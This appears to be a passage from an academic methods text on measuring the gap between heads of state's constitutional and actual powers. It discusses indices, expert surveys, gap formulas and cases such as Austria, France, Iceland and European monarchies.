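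Tavits's results suggest another explanation for part of the bonus. She estimates that holding the presidency gains a party about six points in parliamentary elections, even if the president is a figurehead. The dissolution study's result for weak presidents is too imprecise to exclude a gain of that size. But the same pattern did not appear when the study replaced dissolution power with presidents' other constitutional powers or with direct election, which makes it more likely that dissolution itself matters.

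Formal power did predict outcomes here, provided that the president had allies in government. It also seems to predict what presidents do. The study cites earlier research by Fernandes and Magalhães, who found that presidents with full discretion to dissolve parliament bring about early elections more often than other presidents in semi-presidential systems.

It is less clear whose power the bonus reflects. Austria's president, for example, scores exactly 5 and so counts as strong, although only the government can propose a dissolution. If an allied chancellor picks a good moment and the president agrees, the chancellor deserves most of the credit for the timing. The bonus remained after controlling for the prime minister's dissolution power, so prime ministers' choice of timing is probably not the whole explanation. Still, researchers cannot tell from an election result which ally chose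 the date.

### Party strength or the power of the office

A president who leads the largest party can achieve a lot under almost any constitution. Counts of what presidents achieve therefore reflect their parties as well as their office, and controlling for the number of seats their party holds may not be enough to separate the two effects.

Bucur and Cheibub show in *Presidential Partisanship in Government Formation* how this can mislead. Two earlier studies found that the president and prime minister belong to the same party more often when parliament elects the president, and concluded that such presidents are better at getting their own party into government. But a party that dominates parliament will elect the president and supply the prime minister. Their shared party is then not evidence of presidential influence, because the same government would have formed without the president.

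Bucur and Cheibub therefore left out parliaments in which one party had a majority, and distinguished cases where one party was almost certain to lead the government from those where the result was open. Their data cover 343 government formations in 21 democracies between 1945 and 2015. For each formation, they listed every party that could have supplied the prime minister, 2,985 possibilities in all. They then tested whether the president's party got the post more often than its size, its position in the middle of the political spectrum and its record in office would predict.

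Presidents succeeded in favouring their own parties only when the people had elected them, the constitution let them nominate a prime minister freely, and many parties shared power in parliament. The formal power of nomination therefore predicted the outcome only in some settings.

A simple count of how often presidents use their powers can mislead, as it would for Portugal in 2015. No party had a majority, and President Cavaco Silva asked the sitting prime minister, from the party he had once led, to form a government. The Socialists had already agreed to form a majority with two other parties. Parliament rejected the president's choice, and he then appointed the Socialist candidate. A count would show the president using his power to appoint an ally, although he only delayed a Socialist government.

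In 2004, Romania's newly elected president, Traian Băsescu, persuaded a small party to leave its alliance with the Social Democrats, who had come first in the parliamentary election. A government from his own camp then took office. In 2012, a coalition led by the Social Democrats won over 60 percent of the vote, and Băsescu had little choice but to appoint their leader. He held the same office both times, so the change in his actual power must have come from parliament.

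Bucur and Cheibub's design excludes cabinets of technocrats, as well as presidents and prime ministers without a party, because they have no party to favour. Those are largely the cases in which Amorim Neto and Strøm looked for presidential influence. A president who installs a loyal expert as prime minister would count as powerful in Amorim Neto and Strøm's study but be excluded from Bucur and Cheibub's. *Who's in charge?* (2010), which covers 218 cabinets in 13 semi-presidential systems, treats the president and the parliamentary parties as joint masters of the government, each with influence that depends on both constitutional and electoral authority. On that view, completely removing the effect of party strength would also remove part of the president's actual power. Whether to remove it depends on whether the researcher wants to measure the power of the office or of the president who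 holds it.

### Influence that leaves no public record

A president may persuade a minister over lunch or signal that a candidate would be unwelcome. Researchers can find such influence only by asking the people involved or reading their papers. Case studies are common, and Åberg and Sedelius, in *A Structured Review of Semi-Presidential Studies*, found that 39 percent of 327 publications dealt with one country, while 26 percent compared large numbers of cases. But researchers seldom choose cases that let them draw conclusions about other presidents.

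Köker's work is useful because he connected the two kinds of research. After the statistical analysis, he used its predictions to choose 12 pairs of presidents and cabinets in Estonia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. The pairs included both directly and indirectly elected presidents, and both powerful and weak ones. He conducted 65 interviews with senior presidential advisers, members of parliament, former members of governments and national experts. The interviews confirmed that presidents elected by parliament felt dependent on it and held back. They also showed that presidents sometimes took advantage of quarrels within or between the governing parties to veto bills in otherwise unfavourable conditions, which his statistics had left out.

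In interviews, a former adviser may exaggerate the president's influence, a former minister may play it down, and both may have forgotten who first objected to a bill. Researchers can reduce these problems by interviewing both sides and asking about specific decisions, including bills the president signed and candidates whose names never became public. A dated letter or an earlier draft is better evidence than a general recollection that the president was influential.

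Presidents can also exert influence in public without using a constitutional power. Jastramskis and Pukelis count how often presidents comment in the mainstream media on the performance of the cabinet or individual ministers. They also look at which ministers and policies the president targets and how critical the comments are. This would catch interventions like the press interview Kekkonen gave that helped to stop a constitutional reform. But a high count may again be a sign of weakness, because a president who can settle a matter with a telephone call doesn't need to comment publicly.

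### Personal and informal power

Botelho and Andrade (2017) tried to put such sources of power into an index in *A medição dos poderes presidenciais na América Latina* (*Measuring presidential powers in Latin America*). The index combines constitutional powers in 17 countries with items on party leadership and informal practice, such as whether the president has led the party, how disciplined its members are and whether the discipline comes from individual deals. They identify a president's coalition by how parties vote, not by who sits in the cabinet. This matters in a country like Ecuador, where parties voted with unpopular presidents in return for benefits and denied doing so. The political scientist Mejía Acosta called these arrangements "ghost coalitions".

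Like Siaroff's scores, the index mixes formal powers with practice, so it cannot be used as the measure of practice when calculating the gap between the two. It also changes with every election because a legislative majority adds to the president's score, so it describes a particular president more than the office.

Any index of heads of state also misses a country's most powerful person when that person holds a different office. Baturo and Elkink (2017), in *On the Importance of Personal Sources of Power in Politics*, give the example of Jarosław Kaczyński, who from 2015 dominated Polish politics as an ordinary member of parliament while two of his protégés served as president and prime minister. Vladimir Putin likewise remained Russia's leader as prime minister from 2008 to 2012, although President Dmitry Medvedev had greater formal powers. A low score for Medvedev's actual power would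 be correct, but it would not show that Putin was the one in control.

Baturo and Elkink use Roman terms to distinguish the power of an office (*potestas*) from the influence of the person who holds it (*auctoritas*). They separate the two by following people from one office to another and offices from one holder to the next. They apply this method to Russia, where a monthly survey of experts had rated the 100 most influential people, whatever their position, for two decades.

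Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts score one politician's influence at 9 as president and 8 as prime minister, and a second politician's at 6 and 5. Both score one point higher as president, so the presidency adds one point. The first politician scores three points higher than the second in either office, so that difference comes from the politician, not the office. If the first is prime minister while the second is president, the prime minister has more influence, by 8 to 6, despite holding the weaker office.

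In real cases, politicians usually get a higher office because their influence is already growing, and that growth can be mistaken for an effect of the office. The calculation also needs people who change jobs, so it would be of little use for a presidency as long as Kekkonen's. And because the scores come from experts, the method has the problems of expert judgement that counting acts was supposed to avoid.

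Patronage is especially hard to assign to either the office or the person. A president can appoint loyalists and continue to govern through them after leaving office, so what looks like personal influence comes partly from the old office. Baturo and Elkink leave researchers to decide where to count patronage. In Mexico, the former president Calles held lesser posts while dominating three successors with the help of loyalists in important positions. After Lázaro Cárdenas became president in 1934, he replaced Calles's supporters with his own, and Calles lost his influence.

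## Calculating and explaining the gap between text and practice

Once a head of state has one score for each power on paper and another for the same power in practice, the simplest way to calculate the gap is subtraction:

gap = practice − text

A negative gap means that the head of state can do less than the constitution allows, and a positive gap means that he or she can do more. Both scores have to use the same scale. Scales designed for constitutions rarely suit practice, because "two-thirds can override" describes a rule, not a president's chances of stopping a bill. A scale that suits both can ask how far the head of state controls the outcome:

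- 0: has no effect on it
- 1: can refuse or hold up what others want
- 2: can get his or her own choice if another institution agrees
- 3: can get his or her own choice alone

### Austria and France on the same five powers

The text scores below come from the two constitutions. The scores for practice are illustrative judgements, not the results of an expert survey.

| Power | Austria: text | Austria: practice | France: text | France: practice with an allied majority | France: practice under cohabitation |
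|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the head of government | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Choosing the other ministers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Dismissing the head of government | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Dissolving the lower house | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Directing domestic policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 5 |

Under article 8 of the French constitution, the president alone chooses the prime minister, but appoints the other ministers only on the prime minister's proposal. The prime minister leaves office by presenting the government's resignation, so the president has no written power of dismissal. Article 12 lets the president dissolve the National Assembly after consulting others, though not twice within a year. In *Types of Head of State in European Politics*, Elgie points to articles 20 and 21, under which the government determines the nation's policy and the prime minister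 directs the government.

The scores for practice assume that the government has a majority in parliament. In Austria, that majority can vote out any chancellor it rejects, so the president can only delay the majority's choice of chancellor or briefly interrupt its government.

In France, the president's actual power depends on whom the parliamentary majority supports. Elgie explains that the majority is usually loyal to the president rather than to the prime minister. The president can therefore appoint a loyal prime minister, who directs the government on the president's behalf. The president's power over domestic policy scores only 2 because parliament still has to pass the laws. Under cohabitation, an opposing majority imposes its own prime minister, and the president loses almost all influence over policy but can still dissolve the assembly.

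Austria's total gap is −4. France's is +7 with an allied majority and −2 under cohabitation, although the constitution is the same in both cases. A single figure for France would therefore be misleading unless reported with the political situation it describes.

The Austrian gap also depends on how the coder reads the constitution. Article 74 lets parliament vote out a government, but the table counts the effect of this rule under practice and leaves it out of the text scores for choosing and dismissing a chancellor. A coder who read the articles together could enter 2 for each power, which would halve the Austrian gap to −2. Either choice is defensible, but coders have to make the same one for every country.

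### How uncertainty carries into the gap

The gap inherits the errors in both scores. If SE stands for standard error and *r* for the correlation between the two errors, then

SE of gap = √(SE of text² + SE of practice² − 2 × *r* × SE of text × SE of practice)

Suppose the total for the text has a standard error of 1 and the total for practice has a standard error of 2 (both numbers are invented). If the errors are unrelated, the gap has a standard error of about 2.2. The 95 percent interval for France with an allied majority then runs from 2.6 to 11.4, so the president clearly has more power than the text grants. Austria's interval runs from −8.4 to 0.4, which just includes zero, but the probability that the true gap is negative is still about 96 percent.

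If the errors correlate at 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.7 and Austria's interval narrows to between −7.4 and −0.6. But the errors may correlate only because the experts on practice repeated what the constitution says, along with any misreading of it. Such copying would also pull the gap towards zero, so the researcher would publish a narrow interval around a gap that is too small.

Even two good sets of scores can produce a poor measure of the gap. If both have the same spread and the same reliability, and their errors are unrelated, then

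reliability of gap = (reliability of the scores − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

If the measures of formal and actual power each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.5, the gap between them has a reliability of 0.6. If they correlate at 0.7, the gap's reliability drops to 0.33. The more closely practice follows the text across countries, the more of the variation in the gap is measurement error.

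### False gaps from ready-made indices

Subtracting an existing index of formal powers from an existing index of practice can produce a false gap unless the two are first matched to cover the same powers. For example, a president might be able to pardon anyone but veto nothing, both on paper and in practice. If the formal index covers only vetoes and the index of practice covers only pardons, the president scores 0 on the first and the maximum on the second. Subtraction then gives the largest possible gap, even though the president's powers in practice are exactly those in the constitution.

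Real indices produce milder versions of this error. On Shugart and Carey's four non-legislative powers, Austria scores 5 out of 16 and France 4, or 0.31 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Siaroff's totals, which take practice into account, are 1 and 7 out of 9, or 0.11 and 0.78. Subtracting the first score from the second gives Austria a gap of −0.20 and France one of +0.53. Both signs are plausible, but one of France's points on Siaroff's index is for popular election rather than for a power. Siaroff's list also has items for chairing the cabinet and for emergency powers. The French constitution grants both, but Shugart and Carey's four items include neither. France misses only one of Siaroff's seven items on powers, so it must score on at least one of these two, and the subtraction treats that written power as if the president had gained it in practice.

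Standardising the indices first, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, does not solve the problem. Mataic and Finke did this in a study of religious freedom that compared 21 constitutional freedoms with 65 kinds of restriction. Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt (2023), in *The comparative constitutional compliance database*, call the result a crude proxy because it is unclear whether a given restriction contradicts a constitutional rule. Standardising also removes any shortfall that all countries share. If every president could do exactly half of what the text allowed, every standardised gap would be 0.

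### Residuals and groups

A second way to calculate the gap is to predict practice from the text with a regression across many countries:

practice = *a* + *b* × text + residual

The residual is how much more or less actual power a president has than is typical for the same formal score. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5 on the scale used for Austria and France. The model predicts 5 points of actual power for Austria's president, who has 4, so the residual is −1. It predicts 4.5 for France's president, who has 5 under cohabitation, so the residual is +0.5. Subtraction gave −2 for France because the president under cohabitation has less power than the text allows, but the residual is positive because that is still slightly more than is typical for presidents with similar texts.

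This method works when text and practice have different scales, but the residuals always average zero, so they cannot show that presidents in general fall short of their constitutions. Noise in the text scores also distorts the residuals by flattening the slope *b*. The model then predicts too little power for presidents with strong constitutions, making them appear more powerful than expected.

A third way is to sort countries into four groups, by whether the president is strong or weak on paper and strong or weak in practice. According to Elgie, Cyprus's president is strong on both and Ireland's is weak on both. Iceland's president has many written powers but by convention rarely uses them, while the French president usually has more power than the text suggests. The groups are easy to understand, but they depend heavily on where the researcher sets the cut-off. If the cut-off in the Austrian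 and French example is 7.5 out of 15, Austria's president is strong on paper with 8 points and France's is weak with 7. Lowering a single Austrian score by one point would move Austria to the group that is weak on both. The groups are therefore better for choosing countries to study closely than for measuring the gap between text and practice.

Anckar uses this kind of sorting in *Measuring Presidential Powers: Constitutional Provisions and Political Practice*, which covers all democratic semi-presidential countries from 1850 to 2025. The study looks for presidents who are strong under the constitution but weak in practice, or the reverse, and then for reasons, such as an opposition majority in the legislature. It measures actual power with seven V-Dem questions and constitutional power mainly with a dataset by Åberg and Denk.

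That is probably the database that Åberg and Denk (2024) describe in *Introducing the comparative semi-presidential database (CSPD)*, which covers 1900 to 2021. It records, for example, whether the president can dismiss the cabinet. By that test, Austria belongs to the subtype with the stronger president and France to the one with the weaker president. But the database is designed to classify regimes, while V-Dem's questions also cover matters such as vetoes and domestic policy. To subtract one score from the other validly, Anckar would need a constitutional score for each of the seven questions.

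### How researchers measure gaps in rights and courts

Researchers studying other parts of the constitution have faced the same problems. Voigt (2020) surveyed research on the gap between constitutional text and reality and found few attempts to study it systematically. Gutmann and colleagues have since matched 14 constitutional rules, such as freedom of assembly, with V-Dem's ratings of practice in 175 countries. A country scores 1 for each rule in its constitution that the government respects, 0 for each one the government does not respect, and 0.5 for each rule the constitution lacks.

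Law and Versteeg, who made the first dataset of this kind, instead calculated the share of promised rights that a country upholds. Overall scores from the two methods correlate at 0.92 across all countries, so the choice matters mainly when a constitution promises little. For example, a country that makes one promise and keeps it scores a perfect 1 under Law and Versteeg's method, while a plain average of the 14 scores would give it (1 + 13 × 0.5) / 14, or 0.54. Gutmann and colleagues weight the rules unequally, but the effect is similar.

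Neither method would suit heads of state without changes. Both leave out rights that a government protects although the constitution does not mention them, which makes sense in a study of compliance. Applied to presidents, they would leave out the French president's control over domestic policy. A president can also use less power than the constitution grants without breaking a rule. An Austrian president who never dismisses a government does not violate the constitution, unlike a government that tortures prisoners despite a constitutional ban.

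An earlier index by Metelska-Szaniawska counts deviations in both directions. It totals a country's scores for seven rights on paper and in practice, subtracts the practice total from the paper total, and divides by seven. A country that breaks two promises and fully protects two rights it never promised therefore scores 0, the same as a country where text and practice match. For a head of state, it is better to add up the shortfalls and the excesses separately. In the Austrian example, the shortfall is 4 and the excess is 0.

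V-Dem also asks its experts directly whether members of the executive respect the constitution. Their answers correlate at only 0.67 with the overall score that Gutmann and colleagues calculate from matched rules. On this question China now scores higher than the United States, which Gutmann and colleagues find hard to justify. V-Dem even has ratings for countries that were not yet independent and had no constitution of their own, such as Algeria before 1962. Because the question is so broad, experts may be thinking of different rules when they answer it. A survey about presidents should therefore ask about each power separately.

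Studies of courts disagree about whether text and practice are correlated. *The Puzzling Long-Term Relationship Between De Jure and De Facto Judicial Independence* (Hayo and Voigt) covers 50 countries over 50 years and finds that courts with more independence on paper had slightly less in practice. The rich countries of the OECD accounted for this result, and the relationship was positive elsewhere. *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (Melton and Ginsburg) finds that only the rules on selecting and removing judges increased independence in practice, and that these rules worked in combination.

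When the text hardly predicts practice, *b* is close to zero, so the residual is little more than the score for practice minus the average. A researcher who reported this residual as a gap would be reporting actual power. A total score for many formal rules can also hide the few that have an effect, so it helps to test each power separately before adding them up.

Some causes of the gap, such as corruption, may work in opposite directions for different institutions. *Judicial Independence* (Hayo and Voigt 2024), which uses worldwide data from 1950 to 2018, found that courts were very often less independent than the constitution provided for. The gap tended to be smaller where more actors could block a decision and where the press was freer, and larger where there was more corruption. For presidents, by contrast, *Mind the context* (Raunio and Poyet) links corruption to greater influence,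 based on evidence from European semi-presidential countries between 1960 and 2022.

Research on central banks shows that a measure of practice can easily be misleading. Economists often compare a bank's legal independence with how often its governor changes. Frequent changes suggest that the government controls the bank, but low turnover does not always mean independence, since a governor may keep the job for years by doing whatever the government wants. Turnover also does not correspond to most of the legal rules, so subtracting it from a legal index would produce another false gap.

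### Party control and cohabitation

Elgie attributes differences in the power of European heads of state to constitutional powers, norms of behaviour and, above all, party politics. Parties can widen the gap between formal and actual power either by backing the president or by collapsing. French presidents exceed their written powers because a disciplined majority follows them. In Italy, the collapse of the party system in the early 1990s left President Scalfaro free to choose a prime minister and ministers in 1993. A researcher who tested only whether the president's party held a majority would miss the Italian case.

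The Czech Republic shows a similar range within one country. In *How Strong Is the President in Government Formation?*, Kopeček and Brunclík (2019) sort presidents into five roles by their real influence on forming a government. The roles range from notary, who merely confirms what the parties have agreed, to creator. Czech presidents have played both roles, depending on the timing and on how united the parties were.

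Cohabitation seems to have opposite effects in different countries. Elgie argues that it weakens presidents in France and Romania, where they normally dominate the government through their allies. In Portugal, Bulgaria and Poland, the prime minister is usually the party leader and the president a lesser figure. When an opposing party takes over the government there, the president becomes the main opponent inside the executive and gains prominence. In 2004, President Sampaio of Portugal dissolved parliament during cohabitation, and his party won the election that followed.

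The greater number of vetoes under cohabitation in Bulgaria and Poland, which Elgie cites, is weaker evidence than it looks, because frequent vetoes can be a sign that a president is weak. Sampaio's dissolution of parliament is better evidence, since it changed who governed.

Anckar and Sedelius, in *Cohabitation and Presidential Powers in Dual Executives 1850-2021*, test the effect in all democratic republics with a separate president and prime minister, whether or not the people elect the president. They use only V-Dem's measures of actual power, because constitutions usually stay the same when cohabitation begins. This is a neat way round the problem of matching. If the text is constant, it drops out of the comparison, and any change in practice is a change in the gap:

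change in gap = (practice after − text) − (practice before − text) = practice after − practice before

Errors in scoring the constitution also cancel out. Anckar and Sedelius try several definitions of cohabitation as well, because a president and prime minister from different parties may be old coalition partners, and one or both may have no party.

Their design still has two weak points. First, if cohabitation strengthens presidents in some countries and weakens them in others, the average effect could be close to zero even though the effect in each country is large. They would have to estimate the effect separately for presidents who normally lead their party and those who do not. Second, V-Dem instructs respondents to ignore votes of no confidence when judging the power to dismiss ministers. Because cohabitation adds a hostile majority, those answers may understate its effect.

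### How independently a president can use each power

The wording of a power may indicate how likely it is to remain usable under a hostile government. In *How to Classify and Measure Presidential Powers?*, Kubát and Brunclík therefore classify the powers of the Czech, Polish and Slovak presidents as independent, contingent or shared, and as legislative or non-legislative. The Polish president scores highest, followed by the Czech and then the Slovak, but the differences are small, and none of the three has the executive power needed to govern.

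This scoring separates powers that a president can use alone from those that require a partner, so it would have avoided Shugart and Carey's 4 out of 4 for Austria's dissolution power. But it still mainly measures formal power, though more finely, and a constitutional right to act alone does not guarantee that a president can use it. In the Austrian case, the whole gap comes from choosing and dismissing the chancellor, the two powers that the president can use most independently on paper. The shared powers have no gap because the text already requires the partner's consent.

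### Method of election

If popular election gave presidents the confidence to use their powers fully, directly elected presidents should have less negative gaps than those elected by parliament. Elgie finds that a president's power is a better explanation of how the presidency works than the method of election is. Across 26 European presidents, his power scores average 0.26 for those directly elected and 0.18 for the rest. A few strong presidents, such as those of Cyprus and France, account for the difference. The median is about 0.19 for directly elected presidents and 0.21 for the rest.

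These scores cannot show whether popular election affects the gap, because they average three indices that mix text and practice. One of these, Siaroff's, adds a point for popular election, so the comparison, if anything, favours directly elected presidents.

Changes within a country are more informative. Slovakia and the Czech Republic introduced direct presidential elections in 1999 and 2013 respectively, without increasing the president's powers to match. Brunclík and Kubát's *Semi-presidentialism, Parliamentarism and Presidents* argues that these two countries and Poland have worked in much the same way however they chose their presidents, and classifies all three as parliamentary. Anckar's *Are Popularly Elected Presidents more Powerful?* points to Finland, which has chosen its presidents by very different methods. Finland would be a difficult test, though, because it moved to a direct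 popular vote in the same period that it cut the president's powers.

When the Czech government collapsed in July 2013, Miloš Zeman, who had recently become the country's first directly elected president, appointed a cabinet of his own choice. Parliament refused it a vote of confidence, and an early election followed. Elgie counts this as a success for Zeman, arguing that he got the outcome he wanted. But the cabinet lacked parliament's support, and Zeman's later attempts to gain more influence over the executive failed. A coder would score this episode differently depending on whether the item was "can bring about an early election" or "can install a government", so the outcome has to be specified in the item before anyone looks at the evidence.

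### Norms

Iceland is the clearest European case of a president whose written powers exceed those used in practice. According to Elgie, the presidency replaced a monarchy, and the first presidents saw their role as almost entirely ceremonial. The constitution requires a referendum on any bill the president refuses to sign, but for decades no president refused. Ólafur Ragnar Grímsson was the first to do so, and the government withdrew the bill before the referendum. He later refused to sign two other bills, and voters sided with him both times.

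An expert who had scored this power as 0 before the first refusal would have described what presidents did but underestimated what they could do, because the convention had left the power unused without removing it. In Ireland, using a power had more serious consequences for the president. In 1976 President Ó Dálaigh used his right to send a bill to the Supreme Court. The defence minister criticised him for it, the prime minister refused to accept the minister's resignation, and Ó Dálaigh himself resigned. A score that recorded only his successful use of the power would omit that it led to his resignation.

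*Constitutional Conventions in Central Europe* identifies two or three conventions about forming governments in each of the Czech Republic, Poland and Slovakia. *Power Beyond Constitutions* (2023), which also covers Hungary, argues that such conventions are political in origin and shape how the whole regime works. If so, party politics may partly produce the conventions, even though the two seem to be rival explanations for the gap between text and practice.

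Explanations based on norms can also be circular. If a researcher infers a norm against using a power only from the fact that a president never uses it, that norm cannot then explain the disuse. Independent evidence of the norm could come from what politicians wrote about the power before anyone wanted to use it, or from how they reacted when a president broke with custom.

*Can new constitutions tighten the reins?*, by Metelska-Szaniawska, Gutmann and Voigt, examines constitutional changes in 175 countries since 1900 and finds that governments complied better with the rules after adopting a new constitution, but not after only amending the existing one. This finding concerns obedience to rules rather than the use of powers, so it is only indirect evidence about presidents. It suggests that researchers should test new constitutions and amendments separately when they ask whether practice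 follows the text.

### Public demand

Presidents may also gain power because the public wants them to have it. Raunio and Poyet argue that social conditions, particularly the state of the economy and corruption, increase presidents' influence, and that cohabitation also matters. A discredited government may find it harder to resist a president who claims to speak for the nation.

In a national survey after Finland's presidential election in early 2024, people who distrusted parliament, the government and the parties were more likely to want a stronger and more confrontational president. They were also more willing to reduce the powers of parliament and the prime minister. The survey does not show whether these preferences have changed what any president can do.

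Public opinion may keep practice close to the text. *Intra-Executive Dynamics and Presidential Popularity in Semi-Presidential Regimes* (2024) finds that the public tolerates confrontation mostly from presidents with stronger constitutional powers. A president with weak constitutional powers who confronts the government may therefore lose the popularity that made the attempt seem possible. Popularity also does not automatically bring power. Finland's presidents had approval ratings well above 80 percent for most of the two decades after the constitution of 2000, but their formal influence over domestic policy remained small.

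## Measuring the power of monarchs

The gap between written and actual powers can be wider for a monarch than for almost any president, but most indices leave monarchs out. Shugart and Carey studied elected presidencies, and later researchers largely followed them. Nearly all the definitions of semi-presidentialism that Åberg and Denk compare require a popularly elected president, so they would exclude even a king who could dismiss the government at will. Many political scientists also assume that a powerful hereditary ruler is incompatible with democracy, and Elgie sees no substantive role for monarchs in European politics.

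Constitutions are a poor guide to the actual power of monarchs. Anckar (2021), in *Constitutional monarchies and semi-constitutional monarchies*, gives the example of Norway, where article 3 of the constitution still gives executive power to the king and under article 12 he chooses the government himself. In practice, Norwegian monarchs have had no influence on forming governments since 1928.

### Scoring Denmark and Sweden

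Read literally, Denmark's constitution would give its monarch a high score for power. In Constitute Project's *Denmark 1953* (1953), the king appoints and dismisses the prime minister and the other ministers (section 14). A bill becomes law only if it receives royal assent within 30 days (section 22). The king may call a new election at any time, though a newly appointed prime minister must first appear before parliament (section 32).

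Scored separately on Shugart and Carey's scales, these clauses get 4 for forming the cabinet, 4 for the veto and 3 for dissolution, a total of 11 out of 12. The American president would get only 5: 3 for naming a cabinet that the Senate must confirm, 2 for a veto that takes a two-thirds vote to override and 0 for dissolution.

Other clauses limit the king's power. He exercises his authority "through the Ministers" (section 12). He is not answerable for his actions, while ministers are responsible for the conduct of government (section 13). His signature is valid only if a minister also signs (section 14). The table uses the scale from the comparison of Austria and France, on which 1 means a power to refuse and 3 means full control.

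| Power | Denmark: each clause alone | Denmark: with countersignature | Denmark: if ministers decide | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the head of government | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Approving laws | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dissolving parliament | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Countersignature lowers the scores for appointing a prime minister and calling an election, because the king needs a willing minister for both. It does not affect the score for approving laws, since nobody has to countersign a refusal to sign. A score of 0 requires reading sections 12 and 13 as giving the decisions themselves to the ministers. This reading is reasonable, because it would be odd to let someone who cannot be held responsible make the decisions, but the text never says that ministers' advice is binding. Goplerud and Schleiter similarly assign monarchs' dissolution powers to the government or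 prime minister.

If the Danish monarch scores 0 on all three powers in practice, the gap is −7, −5 or 0, depending on the reading. Denmark could therefore have one of the largest gaps in a study or no gap.

Sweden is much easier to code because the monarch has no part in choosing the prime minister, making laws or calling extra elections. Under the constitution of 1974, the speaker of parliament proposes a prime minister and parliament votes on the proposal. Parliament passes laws, the government promulgates them, and the government can call an extra election.

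The previous constitution, from 1809, gave the monarch executive power and a share of legislative power. But according to Anckar, Swedish monarchs had lost all influence on forming governments by 1918. The gap between their formal and actual power to form governments therefore lasted more than half a century, and it closed because the constitution changed while practice stayed the same. A researcher who sees such a gap shrink should check whether the formal or the actual score changed.

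### Democracies with powerful monarchs

Anckar used V-Dem's expert ratings of actual practice to measure how often monarchs have shared power in democracies. The study covers 20 democratic monarchies between 1800 and 2017, with 1,243 yearly observations. It leaves out countries such as Canada, where a governor-general represents the British monarch.

Anckar calls a democracy a semi-constitutional monarchy if the monarch has power in at least one of four areas: the executive, legislation, domestic policy or dissolving the legislature. If the monarch has power in none of them, the country is a constitutional monarchy. Anckar sets the threshold low because few democracies would meet a higher one. A country with a very powerful monarch would usually not count as a democracy. Because the study leaves out most such countries, it cannot show how powerful monarchs are in general.

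Anckar started with nine V-Dem questions but dropped the one on appointing the prime minister, because the experts had credited many monarchs with this power who only make the final, formal appointment. This supports the suspicion that experts sometimes report what the constitution says rather than who holds power in practice, although V-Dem's wording is part of the reason, since it counts a head of state as having the power if their approval is necessary. On each of the other eight questions, monarchs had the power in 72 to 386 of the yearly observations.

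Seventeen of the 20 countries were semi-constitutional monarchies at some point:

| Areas in which the monarch had power | Countries and periods |
|---|---|
| All four | Bhutan, under its 2008 constitution; Greece, 1864–1914 and 1946–67; Thailand, in democratic periods since the 1970s; Liechtenstein and Monaco, for decades and still in 2017 |
| Three | Luxembourg, for decades and still in 2017; Spain, 1977; Sweden, from 1911 to about 1917; Yugoslavia, 1921–28 |
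| One or two | Belgium, 1918 and 1959; Italy, 1919–21; Laos, 1954–58; Lesotho, until 2016; Nepal, 1991–2001; the Netherlands, 1945; Norway, early in its democratic period; Tonga, 2012–17 |

That leaves Denmark, Japan and the United Kingdom as the only countries whose monarchs never qualified. Denmark is a surprising case, because King Christian X dismissed the government of Carl Theodor Zahle in March 1920 in a dispute over the border with Germany. The trade unions threatened a general strike, and the king had to replace his new cabinet within about a week. V-Dem's experts are supposed to ignore such repercussions, so they should have counted the dismissal as successful.

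The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1968 that a ruling monarch who accepts democracy will eventually lose power or try to stop the change, a problem he called the king's dilemma. Anckar's results largely support this. Almost all the powerful monarchs held powers that dated from before democracy, and few kept them for long. In Sweden and Spain, democracy survived and the monarch's power disappeared. In Greece, Italy, Laos, Nepal, Thailand and Yugoslavia, democracy broke down at least once. The kings of Yugoslavia and Nepal caused the breakdown by seizing power, but in Laos the army was responsible, having forced out the prime minister.

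Liechtenstein, Luxembourg and Monaco are the main exceptions, and Anckar concludes that small size helps powerful monarchs survive in a democracy. One proposed reason is that people in a tiny state feel closer to their ruler. The evidence is thin because it comes mainly from these three countries. V-Dem does not cover Liechtenstein or Monaco, so Anckar classified them from other sources. It covers Luxembourg, but Anckar notes that the grand duke had significantly less power in practice than on paper.

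### Anckar and Fredriksson's dataset

Carsten Anckar and Cecilia Fredriksson have also built a dataset that classifies whole political systems. The current version, *Political Regimes of the World Dataset, v.3.0* (2025), covers 1800 to 2024. It divides democracies into republics and monarchies, and the monarchies into parliamentary monarchies and a small group of "semi-monarchies". Absolute monarchies are a separate category of autocracy.

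As Åberg and Denk explain, Anckar and Fredriksson treat executive power as shared if the head of state meets at least one of four criteria:

- has the power to chair cabinet meetings
- is in charge of foreign policy
- has a central role in forming or dismissing governments
- can dissolve the legislature at will

The criteria do not include popular election, so the same test can apply to a king and a president. But a head of state who only chairs the cabinet passes the test, as does one who meets all four criteria, so the classification cannot replace a score.

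The test also covers different powers from Anckar's 2021 study. A monarch who controlled only foreign policy would share power under the dataset's criteria but not in the study, because the study relies on V-Dem, which has no question on foreign policy. A monarch who could only veto bills would share power in the study but not in the dataset.

This may help explain why the lists of countries differ. Anckar's *Semi presidential systems and semi constitutional monarchies* used an early version of the dataset up to 2015 and named only Liechtenstein and Monaco as current examples. The 2021 study added Luxembourg, Bhutan and Tonga. Researchers counting the democracies that have a powerful monarch should therefore run their analysis with both lists.

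### Sweden's king and Liechtenstein's prince

V-Dem does not rate Liechtenstein, but its questions can still be used to compare the country's prince with a ceremonial monarch. Sweden's king would get the lowest answer, "no", on appointing ministers, dismissing them, vetoing laws and dissolving the legislature, while the prince would get a "yes" on all four.

According to Anckar, the prince appoints the government, which needs the confidence of both prince and parliament. On V-Dem's scale, this is a power to appoint ministers with the legislature's consent, the middle of five answers. The prince can also veto laws and dissolve parliament. Parliament cannot override the veto, so the veto power would get the highest answer.

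Liechtenstein's princes have used these powers or threatened to, which is good evidence that the powers are real. Before a 2011 referendum on legalising abortion, Hereditary Prince Alois, who exercises the prince's powers, announced that he would refuse to sign the law. Voters narrowly rejected the proposal, so he never had to refuse. A count of vetoes would not include this case, and it is impossible to say how many people voted differently because of the threat.

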